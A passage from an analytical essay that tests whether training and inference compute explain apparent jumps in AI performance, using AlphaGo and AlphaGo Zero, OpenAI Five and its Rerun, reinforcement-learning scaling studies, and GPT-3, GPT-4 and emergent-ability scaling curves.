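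Hardware does not easily explain why Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, was weaker than AlphaGo. Its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo had on a single machine, although it used only 8 CPUs. The program's rank of 5 dan corresponds to roughly 1,700 on DeepMind's scale, about 1,000 points below AlphaGo with two GPUs. Ranks from an online server convert only loosely to tournament ratings, and the ranked version may have used fewer than 64 GPUs, but an error of 1,000 points is unlikely. Zen19X fits Brundage's account better. It briefly held a rank of 7 dan, which corresponds to about 2,160, almost level with AlphaGo on one GPU.

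DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with and without a new component, the value network, on the same eight-GPU machine. AlphaGo scored 2,416 without the network and 2,890 with it. The value network therefore added 474 points at equal inference compute, more than two years of progress at the 200 points a year that Christiano estimates for Go programs before AlphaGo.

### Giving the older programs a cluster

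AlphaGo's advantage would have been smaller if Crazy Stone or Zen could have used the same cluster well. Brundage suggested trying this, but nobody did. Some evidence about how similar programs responded to more compute predates AlphaGo.

In *Go questions*, Laskos asked on a game-programming forum how much doubling a program's speed improved its play at Go. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, answered that it added about 100 Elo points in games between programs, with diminishing returns and probably less benefit against humans. AlphaGo's cluster had about 38 times as many CPUs as Crazy Stone's machine, or slightly more than five doublings. At 100 points per doubling, the extra hardware would have raised Crazy Stone's rating by about 520 points to 2,450, still about 690 points below AlphaGo's.

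Experiments with MoGo, another tree-search program, support a gain of this size. In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues spread MoGo's search over 32 machines, and it won 95 per cent of games against the single-machine version, which corresponds to about 515 points for five doublings. AlphaGo gained only 250 points when DeepMind moved it from one machine to the cluster, so the older programs might have gained as much from the cluster as AlphaGo did, or more. They would still have been far behind, because AlphaGo already led by 961 points on one machine.

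A constant 100 points per doubling is probably too generous at high levels of compute. Bourki and colleagues also had MoGo play against itself with twice as many simulations per move:

| Simulations per move | Score of the version with twice as many | Equivalent in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 58.5% | 60 |

The value of a doubling fell by more than four-fifths over this range. In tests of Fuego, an open-source program, each doubling also added less than the one before, and a curve fitted to the results levelled off well below expert play.

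MoGo had particular trouble with capturing races, where two groups of stones try to capture each other. In one position that a beginner could handle, the race was already won and the right move was elsewhere on the board. MoGo found a good move every time with 1,000 simulations, but only 58 per cent of the time with 30,000. The extra computation made its play worse because its simulated games gave wrong results for such races. Bourki and colleagues found that adding a specialised solver for these races gave only limited help.

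Coulom expected that Crazy Stone would still lose to professionals even if it ran a million times faster, and said that better algorithms were needed. He had noticed that improvements measured against similar programs were about half as large against GNU Go, which worked differently. If the same halving applied to games against AlphaGo, the 520 points from a larger machine would shrink to about 260.

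Some other evidence favours Brundage. A poster in *Intell 48-core CPU scales to 1k cores* quoted 120 to 150 points per doubling for Go, based on an earlier scaling study. At 150 points, Crazy Stone would need about 270 times its original compute to match AlphaGo's cluster version. The cluster's CPUs alone provided 38 times that compute. To make up the rest, each GPU would have to be worth about 42 CPUs to Crazy Stone, which could not use GPUs.

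Large clusters were also less unusual in Go than Brundage's search suggested. Coulom mentioned that Pachi, another open-source program, ran on a cluster with 1,280 processor cores. The thesis *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes running the Go program Gomorra on 2,048 cores. Developers had tried tree search with about as many cores as AlphaGo had CPUs, but none of their programs had beaten a professional without a handicap.

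### The network without any search

DeepMind's tournament does not support Brundage's claim that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without tree search. The policy network that AlphaGo used in its search had a rating of 1,517 when it chose moves alone, about 400 points below Crazy Stone, and it won 8 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone. It won all its games against Zen, but it played so few that the margin of error for its win rate extends down to 65 per cent.

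The network beat some earlier programs without searching ahead. The version improved by self-play won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best previous network had won 11 per cent, a difference of about 660 Elo points. Neither network searched ahead, so very little of this gain could have come from inference compute.

Brundage's comparison adjusts for inference compute but not for training compute. DeepMind used 50 GPUs for about three weeks to train the policy network on human games, for a day to improve it through self-play, and for a week to train the value network. That comes to about 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the compute used to generate the self-play games. All the versions in DeepMind's hardware test, including the one with a single GPU, used networks trained this way.

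The effect of correcting for training compute depends on which program is given the other's amount. Earlier Go programs learned simple weighted combinations of board features, so they would probably have gained little from AlphaGo's 1,450 GPU-days of training. AlphaGo's networks would have been much weaker without that training.

### AlphaGo Zero

Two years after the match with Fan Hui, DeepMind published a version that made the inference-hardware explanation much weaker. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared it with earlier versions at five seconds a move:

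| Version | Opponent or achievement | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, the rating rose by 1,119 points in ten months, while the number of TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, fell by a factor of twelve. Adjusting for inference compute makes this jump larger because Master used fewer TPUs. Okun, reporting from AlphaGo's 2017 match against Ke Jie, gives a similar tenfold reduction in computation, although he mentions one TPU instead of four.

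Some of the improvement clearly came from network design. DeepMind trained four types of network on the same self-play games and gave each the same search time. Replacing the older layers with a residual design, in which signals can skip past layers, added more than 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600, partly because a single network takes less computation to run.

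AlphaGo Zero's network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, more than 1,100 points above Crazy Stone's rating in the earlier tournament. Brundage's claim about the network alone was wrong for the 2015 version of AlphaGo but true for AlphaGo Zero two years later.

Brundage had also suggested that AlphaGo's success might depend on its large collection of human games, and that nobody could tell until DeepMind trained a version without them. DeepMind did so with AlphaGo Zero. A network trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Human data was therefore unnecessary, though replacing it took a great deal of computation.

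### How much training compute was needed

The strongest version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. A typical game lasts about 150 moves, and each move took 1,600 simulations, so training required about 7 trillion network evaluations. A network of this size needs roughly 35 billion operations per evaluation, which gives a total of about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate is rough because it assumes a game length and leaves out the compute used to update the network.

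Most of that compute went into extending AlphaGo Zero's lead. A version with half as many layers overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. If it produced games at a steady rate, it had played about 2.5 million by then. Allowing for the smaller network, those games would have taken about 4 per cent of the self-play computation used in the 40-day run.

Later programs reduced the required compute further. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, which Silver (2017) presents as a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. KataGo's developer, David Wu, then reported that it had surpassed ELF OpenGo's final model after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, with about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. Much of the original training compute was therefore needed only because more efficient methods had not yet been developed. However, Wu could build on methods that DeepMind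 had already shown to work, so KataGo's lower compute does not show what a small team could have done in 2015.

Inference compute still mattered to these programs, and the new networks made extra search more valuable. *ELF OpenGo* reports that doubling the number of simulations added about 200 points even for the final model, twice Coulom's figure for Crazy Stone. AlphaGo Zero's results are broadly consistent with this. Its five-second search ran roughly 20,000 simulations, or about 14 doublings from a single evaluation, and added 2,130 points, an average of about 150 per doubling.

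### Christiano's estimate of the lead

Christiano estimated the size of AlphaGo's jump in a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expects AI progress to be abrupt and regarded AlphaGo as evidence for this. Christiano expects more gradual progress and began by arguing that the jump was smaller than people thought.

Christiano's first estimate used stones, the unit of handicap in Go. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012. About four years later, AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger. One of those stones came from extra inference compute, so AlphaGo Fan was close to the trend. AlphaGo Zero was about eight stones stronger still. Christiano attributed about three stones of the total lead to compute and put AlphaGo Zero five or six years ahead of schedule.

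Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone looking back could try different metrics until one made the past look predictable. He asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He also thought that going from amateur 5 dan to the level of the best professionals in four years was a huge leap in any unit.

Christiano replied that he was using a stone to mean a fixed number of Elo points, the difference that one stone makes between strong amateurs. His trend also came from a graph published before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the explanation of the unit. Christiano then redid the calculation directly in Elo, and his estimate went up:

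- AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 system.
- At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress.
- Five years had passed, so it was 11 years ahead.
- At least 2 of those years came from inference hardware, and games between related programs exaggerate rating differences, which suggested 7 to 9 years.

His final guess, taking everything into account, was about 10 years.

The hardware deduction may count some growth twice, because the five years already subtracted include ordinary hardware growth. Two years of progress is 400 points, which corresponds to 42 times as much compute at the Go regression's slope of 246 points per tenfold increase. If compute doubled every year, ordinary growth would account for a factor of 32 by 2017, so only the remaining factor of 1.3, or about 30 points, should be deducted. If Christiano meant two years of compute growth on top of normal growth,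 his deduction is correct. He did not say whether he meant this, so the lead before any correction for related opponents is between 9 and 11 years.

His starting date also seems to be wrong. The 3,200-point gap matches the difference between AlphaGo Zero and the 2015 version of Crazy Stone in DeepMind's 2016 paper. With only two years elapsed, the raw lead is about 14 years. If we start instead from a real 2012 program, which was one or two ranks weaker, the lead is 12 to 14 years.

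The rate of past progress matters even more. The Go regression gives 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s, instead of Christiano's 200. At 84 points a year, AlphaGo Zero was about 37 years ahead. A rank may be worth fewer Elo points among weaker players. If so, progress of one stone a year would have meant slower Elo growth in the early decades, and the more recent rate is the better one to use. But Yudkowsky's concern about hindsight applies more strongly to this choice of rate than to the choice between stones and Elo.

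### The jump that remains

These estimates all compare AlphaGo with the 2015 version of Crazy Stone and assume a trend of 200 points a year:

| Comparison | Lead in Elo | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on its cluster, October 2015 | 1,211 | 6 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 961 | 5 |
| AlphaGo on its cluster, with Crazy Stone given 520 points for similar hardware | 691 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 3,256 | 14 |
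| AlphaGo Zero, with extra inference hardware deducted | 3,004 | 13 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with hardware deducted and gains since AlphaGo Fan halved | 1,983 | 8 |

The hardware deduction for AlphaGo Zero is 250 points, which is Christiano's 400 minus the 150 that two years of normal growth would have brought. The gains since AlphaGo Fan are halved because, in Coulom's experience, ratings between similar programs exaggerate improvement. This correction is rough, since nobody has measured the exaggeration for AlphaGo.

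Brundage was right that hardware accounted for part of AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui. Giving the older programs a similar cluster reduces that version's lead, and using Zen19X as the baseline would remove about another year, leaving it two to four years ahead of trend. AlphaGo Zero's lead is much harder to explain this way. It was still about eight years ahead after both corrections, and Christiano's guess of ten is reasonable.

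None of these figures is adjusted for training compute, because the older programs had no good way to use it. With only as much training compute as an earlier Go program used, AlphaGo Zero's method would probably have kept little or none of its lead.

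## OpenAI Five and the compute used to train it

OpenAI Five was a program that learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and sees only the parts of the map near friendly units. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil. Unlike AlphaGo, it did not search ahead during play. It ran a network of about 159 million parameters 7.5 times a second for each hero. This took very roughly 12 billion operations a second for the whole team, which a home computer could manage. Adjusting its result for compute therefore depends almost entirely on the compute used to train it.

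OG played a reduced version of the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and that the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts set the order in which the program's heroes bought items and learned abilities. The program also received the state of the game as numbers, so it had everything visible to its team at once, while a human has to click around the map. OpenAI (2019) tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the program did not learn the new ones fast enough to reach professional level before the match.

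After beating OG, OpenAI Five played 7,257 online games against the public and won 99.4 per cent of them. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. Excluding those games, OpenAI Five won 99.0 per cent.

### An existing algorithm at a much larger scale

OpenAI Five learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a published algorithm already used on smaller problems. The network gives each available action a probability. After a stretch of play, PPO raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected and lowers that of the rest, while limiting how much one update can change the network's behaviour. The program trained without records of human games, playing 80 per cent of its games against its current self and 20 per cent against older versions.

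A Dota game lasts about 45 minutes and requires some 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Most researchers, including OpenAI's own, had thought that learning over such long periods would require new kinds of algorithm. When OpenAI Five began beating amateur teams, OpenAI (2018) concluded that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", at least when developers run them at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring.

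OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams in August 2018 at The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI attributed its improvement between those defeats and its later win over OG to eight times more training compute. The final version won 99.9 per cent of its games against the August version.

A score of 99.9 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 1,200 Elo points. If the eightfold increase in compute had produced all of it, a tenfold increase would add about 1,300 points, more than five times what Thompson and colleagues found in chess and Go. But other things had changed too. The two versions played on the latest release of the game, which the August version had not been trained on. OpenAI had also doubled the width of the network's main layer three days after the program's last match at The International, raising the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million.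 The program's total experience of the game grew only 4.5-fold, from 10,000 to 45,000 years of play, so the larger network probably accounts for much of the remaining increase in compute.

### The curve of skill against compute

Berner and colleagues measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. They set random play at 0, and a difference of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80 per cent of games. OpenAI's hand-scripted program, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, rated about 105. The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG rated 254.

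The rating rose quickly to about 200 as training compute increased, then more slowly. Part of the early rise comes from the scale, because an 80 per cent win rate over a weaker version is always worth 8.3 points, and learning to beat bad players consistently is easy. The later part of the curve is probably too steep. Berner and colleagues tested every version on the final release of the game, which put older versions at a disadvantage, and they think this contributed to a bend in the curve at about three-quarters of the total compute. Around that time they had installed a major game update and given the network control of a new action. Most of the reference opponents were also earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and Coulom had found in Go that ratings between similar programs exaggerate improvement.

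### Which training compute to count

By the time of its match with OG, OpenAI Five had used 770 petaflop/s-days of training compute, give or take 50. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. The total depends on several decisions about what to include.

The compute figure for OpenAI Five covers only the computation that updated the network. The machines that did this made up about 30 per cent of the cost of the training run. Another 30 per cent went on GPUs that ran the network during the training games, 30 per cent on CPUs that ran the game itself, and the rest on overheads. The earlier estimate of 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero includes the self-play games but leaves out the updates. AlphaGo Zero's figure is three times as large, but because the two figures cover different parts of training, this does not show that it needed more compute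 than OpenAI Five.

The figure also leaves out abandoned work. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over ten months, because the team often had to restart or go back to an earlier version. The official run began on 30 June 2018, so the count excludes the training of the version that beat amateur and semi-professional teams earlier that month.

Deciding which compute to count is harder when training carries over between versions. The game's developer kept changing the rules, and OpenAI kept changing the network and its inputs. Instead of starting again each time, the engineers used a technique they called surgery, which transfers the old parameters into a new network so that it plays as well as before. New inputs, for example, start with weights of zero, so the network ignores them until training adjusts those weights. The engineers did this more than twenty times. If they had restarted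 after five months, the usual convention would have left those five months out of the count, although the project would have used the same amount of compute.

### Rerun

After retiring OpenAI Five, the team trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game, network and code. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute. Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, a lead of at least 676 Elo points, and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

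| What is counted | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 150 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| OpenAI Five up to the match with OG | 770 | 6.7 × 10²² |
| OpenAI Five until its retirement | 820 | 7.1 × 10²² |
| Both runs | 970 | 8.4 × 10²² |

With hindsight, more than four-fifths of the first run's compute was unnecessary. Some of it was used to train the program on rules that later changed, and some to train it with settings that the team later improved. Surgery also seems to have limited the program's skill, since the original levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached. But the team could not have started with Rerun, because they learned the final settings from the first run. Surgery also saved time. Berner and colleagues estimate that the realistic alternative, restarting after each of twenty major changes, would have taken 40 months instead of ten.

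The right figure depends on the question. Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days better indicates how much compute another laboratory would have needed if it already had OpenAI's code and settings. Achieving the result for the first time took at least the 770 petaflop/s-days used before the match, plus the uncounted experiments. If each tenfold increase in compute adds about 240 Elo points, as in chess and Go, using 820 petaflop/s-days instead of 150 would change a compute adjustment by nearly 180 points.

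The choice also affects measures of algorithmic progress that hold performance fixed. On such a measure, Rerun represents more than a fivefold gain within months, although it used the same learning algorithm. A wasteful original run makes later work look more efficient. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, acknowledge a similar problem with their 44-fold estimate for image recognition. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the estimate would have been 30-fold.

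### Paying for speed

Even a clean run like Rerun does not show the minimum compute needed, because OpenAI also used extra compute to finish sooner. Berner and colleagues tested this tradeoff by varying the batch size, the amount of game experience that goes into each update of the network. Doubling the batch takes about twice as many machines, so the total compute would stay the same if training then finished in half the time.

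In small experiments covering early training, larger batches sped up training less than proportionally. A batch of 983,000 time steps, the size Rerun used, was eight times the baseline but reached a TrueSkill of 175 only about 2.5 times as fast, so it took about 3.2 times as much compute. With the baseline batch, Rerun might have taken five months instead of two but used far fewer operations in total.

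That saving may not hold for a whole run. The benefit of large batches grew as the programs improved, and a rating of 175 is early in training. The team also didn't retune the other settings for each batch size. Still, two developers using the same method could report training compute that differs by a factor of two or three because one wanted to finish sooner.

### Was it just compute?

OpenAI Five is good evidence that no new learning algorithm was necessary, but weaker evidence that compute was sufficient, because Rerun beat the original program after training with a fifth of the compute. Something other than compute must explain why Rerun was better.

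Much of the work went into making the extra hardware useful. At first, the machines playing the games sent back their experience only when a game had finished. By then it could be hours old, and updates based on it were often useless or harmful. In later tests, a delay of a few minutes slowed learning significantly. Reusing each piece of experience two or three times halved the speed of learning, and reusing it eight times could prevent the program from learning to play competently at all. A developer who ran PPO carelessly on the same machines might have made little progress.

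Human knowledge of the game also helped. The team drew on its own experience of Dota to choose extra rewards for things like collecting resources and killing opponents. When Berner and colleagues rewarded only winning and losing, the program still reached a rating of 155, well above the scripted program, but learned much more slowly. In an earlier one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI found that removing the extra rewards made training about ten times slower. Brundage's proposal to adjust for human effort as well as compute would matter a good deal here.

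The smooth curve of skill against compute doesn't show whether there was a jump, because it describes only the new method and no one had a curve for older Dota programs to compare it with. The scripted program did not learn, so no amount of extra training compute would have let it catch up. The closest thing to a test of other learning methods is a remark by Berner and colleagues that they considered several early in the project, including Q-learning and evolutionary strategies, and that PPO was the first to make progress. They did not scale up the others.

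AI Impacts' formula can't be applied here because it divides by the normal rate of progress, and there was no long series of comparable Dota programs from which to calculate that rate. Raw performance improved quickly. OpenAI Five first beat the scripted program with a version from April 2018, and it beat the world champions less than a year later. The scale of its training was less exceptional, as two other projects from the same period, including DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, matched or slightly exceeded it.

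### Scaling studies of reinforcement learning

Later researchers have tried to find out whether performance in games rises predictably with training compute. The choice of scale for measuring performance makes this difficult. In the shooting game StarPilot, a player earns a point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. Reaching an average score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more skill. The scores of a steadily improving program can therefore rise unevenly.

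Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, avoided this by measuring performance in compute. A program's "intrinsic performance" is the least training compute with which any model in the same family, of whatever size, reaches the same score. The best results then form a straight line against compute by definition, so that line is no evidence of smooth progress. The real finding concerns how performance depends on the size of the model and the amount of experience:

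I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each game. A small N or a small E can limit performance. The equation fitted performance in several games after an initial period of training, including a one-against-one version of Dota 2. It implies that the best model size grows as a power of the compute budget, though Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact exponents.

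The Dota result was also checked against TrueSkill, which does not have compute built in. The two agreed closely except at high ratings, perhaps because the models were approaching the best play their model family could achieve. This exception matters for extrapolation because records are set at high ratings.

Two-player board games give similar results. Jones (2021) and later Neumann and Gros found that the Elo ratings of programs trained by AlphaZero's method rose predictably with training compute, at least within a certain range. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extended the approach to single-player games and tested its predictions on larger training runs, which earlier studies had mostly not done. They had pairs of programs play the same set of levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated Elo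 ratings from the results.

Zheng and colleagues fitted a line to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP in StarPilot and in Craftax, a survival game. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 rating points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. These slopes are similar to those for chess and Go, but the ratings come from a different kind of contest, so the similarity may be a coincidence. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred times beyond the fitted range, ratings in both games were about 80 points below the line, at the level it predicts for less than half the compute. That is a fairly small error for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it is in the direction one would expect if returns to compute were diminishing.

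The trend can also hide reversals. In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at three times that compute, and led again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the models were replacing fighting with a more rewarding skill, entering a dungeon. Such a switch needs little extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. They doubt that one scaling law holds for every game.

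Their largest Craftax run reached 54.0 per cent of the maximum score, compared with a previous published best of 20.6 per cent. It used A2C, an algorithm from 2016 that is simpler than PPO, and 135 billion frames of experience instead of 4 billion. As with OpenAI Five, an old algorithm produced a large jump in raw performance once someone trained it for long enough. But the comparison uses the earlier method's published score from a much shorter run, so it doesn't show how that method would have done with 135 billion frames.

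## Language model jumps plotted against training compute

GPT-3 is a cleaner test than OpenAI Five of how much of a jump compute can explain, because a scaling curve for language models had already been published. OpenAI researchers released it in January 2020, four months before the company described GPT-3. Nobody had a scaling curve for Dota 2 before OpenAI Five set its record.

### Loss and the power law

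A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Researchers average this over text the model did not train on. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0, and halving the probability of every correct token adds 0.69 to the loss.

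Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power of compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, and C₀ is a fitted constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸. The formula assumes that the developer has enough text and picks the best model size for each budget. It gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day and 2.37 for ten. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by 11 per cent and raises the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) from 7.0 to 9.4 per cent. The next tenfold increase cuts the already reduced loss by another 11 per cent.

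Kaplan and colleagues also recommended how to use a larger compute budget, but this advice turned out to be wrong. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model. The schedule gradually shrinks each update, so a run measured partway through looks worse than one planned to end at that point. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

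Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the formula with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text completely. The 2020 formula has no such floor, so it implies that enough compute would bring the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to flatten before then.

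To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on the MMLU exam, more than seven points above Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) had already reported that, on many kinds of text, Gopher departed from the trend line fitted to smaller models in the same family. It suggested that either Gopher was under-trained or the power law was breaking down, and Chinchilla's results favour the first explanation.

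The scaling curve used to judge a jump can itself reflect inefficient training. GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's twenty. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same training compute, so its lead counts as progress in methods, although its developers had mainly changed how they divided that compute between model size and training data.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

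GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI has historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Under the 2020 formula, a hundredfold increase should cut the loss by 21 per cent.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used GPT-2's architecture with one change to how the model attends to earlier text. They trained eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3, and found that the loss followed the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute with at most a slight departure. The Penn Tree Bank, an older collection of text, allows a rough check. Perplexity on it, which is the exponential of the loss, fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3, equivalent to a 16 per cent fall in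 loss. The formula's 21 per cent applies to text like the training data, so the two figures need not match exactly.

GPT-3's task scores rose sharply too, but some of the gain came from a better prompt format rather than from compute. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the previous record was 68.0 per cent, held by a model with 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 reached 76.2 per cent with no examples and 86.4 per cent when given some solved examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. With that format, a version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters also beat the old record. The format raised the full GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20, so anyone who tried it only on the smallest model would have thought it a bad idea.

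### GPT-4's predicted loss

Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the prediction by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. They found that the average of −log(pass rate) falls roughly as a power of compute. The method works only when the smaller models sometimes succeed, because the logarithm can't be estimated when the measured pass rate is zero. They therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for five groups,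 but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

Other results were harder to foresee. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4's best-known result was on a simulated bar exam, where it scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI reports no advance prediction for that exam. The percentiles make the improvement look larger than the scores do, which rose from 213 to 298 out of 400. In the same set of tests, GPT-4 scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest.

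### What being on the curve establishes

The GPT-3 result is stronger evidence than the GPT-4 result that compute explains the jumps. GPT-3's curve came from earlier work on nearly the same method, so a reader of the 2020 scaling paper could have predicted GPT-3's loss from its training compute. OpenAI fitted GPT-4's curve to small models trained with the same methods as GPT-4. The close fit shows that those methods scaled smoothly, but not how far the new curve lay from GPT-3's. Outsiders can't measure that distance from the report because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute and plotted it as 1.

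Neither result shows that earlier kinds of language model would have reached the same level. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the older LSTM needed an estimated 77 times as much compute as the Transformer at 2017 budgets, and the gap was widening. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives GPT-3's training compute as 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if the ratio had stayed at 77, an LSTM would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match GPT-3, close to what the hundredfold rule implies for GPT-4. The ratio comes from very small models, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that replacing the LSTM with the Transformer had nearly the same effect as the increase in compute from one GPT generation to the next.

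"On the curve" therefore means a gain was predictable from compute for an already known method. This rules out a new breakthrough in loss between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The larger departure from past methods, if there was one, came earlier.

### Abrupt scores on a smooth loss

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but most people care about what the model can do. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³ FLOP. This fivefold difference suggests that no ability has a fixed compute threshold. Wei and colleagues agree, noting that better data could lower the scale at which an ability appears.

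Their history of a test called Word in Context shows how a flat curve can mislead. In this test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind, later beat chance after training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. An analyst who had extended the flat line from smaller models would have credited the whole improvement to a new method.

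Schaeffer and colleagues replied that scoring rules create most of this abruptness. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the marker gives credit only if all five are right. If p is the chance of getting each token right and the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p⁵. A scoring rule that counts wrong tokens gives an average of 5(1 − p) errors, which falls steadily as p rises:

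| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

A model whose per-token accuracy improves from 20 to 40 per cent has made as much progress as one that improves from 80 to 100, but its exam score barely rises. On a test of only a hundred questions, it could easily score zero both before and after the improvement.

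Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on the GPT-3 family with four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they replaced all-or-nothing marking with a count of token errors, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with scale. When they kept the strict marking but added more test questions, they found that the small models had low but non-zero accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tasks, they found that two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities.

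Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that this improvement does not predict the scale at which the score will start to rise. The strict score may also be the one that matters, since an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit.

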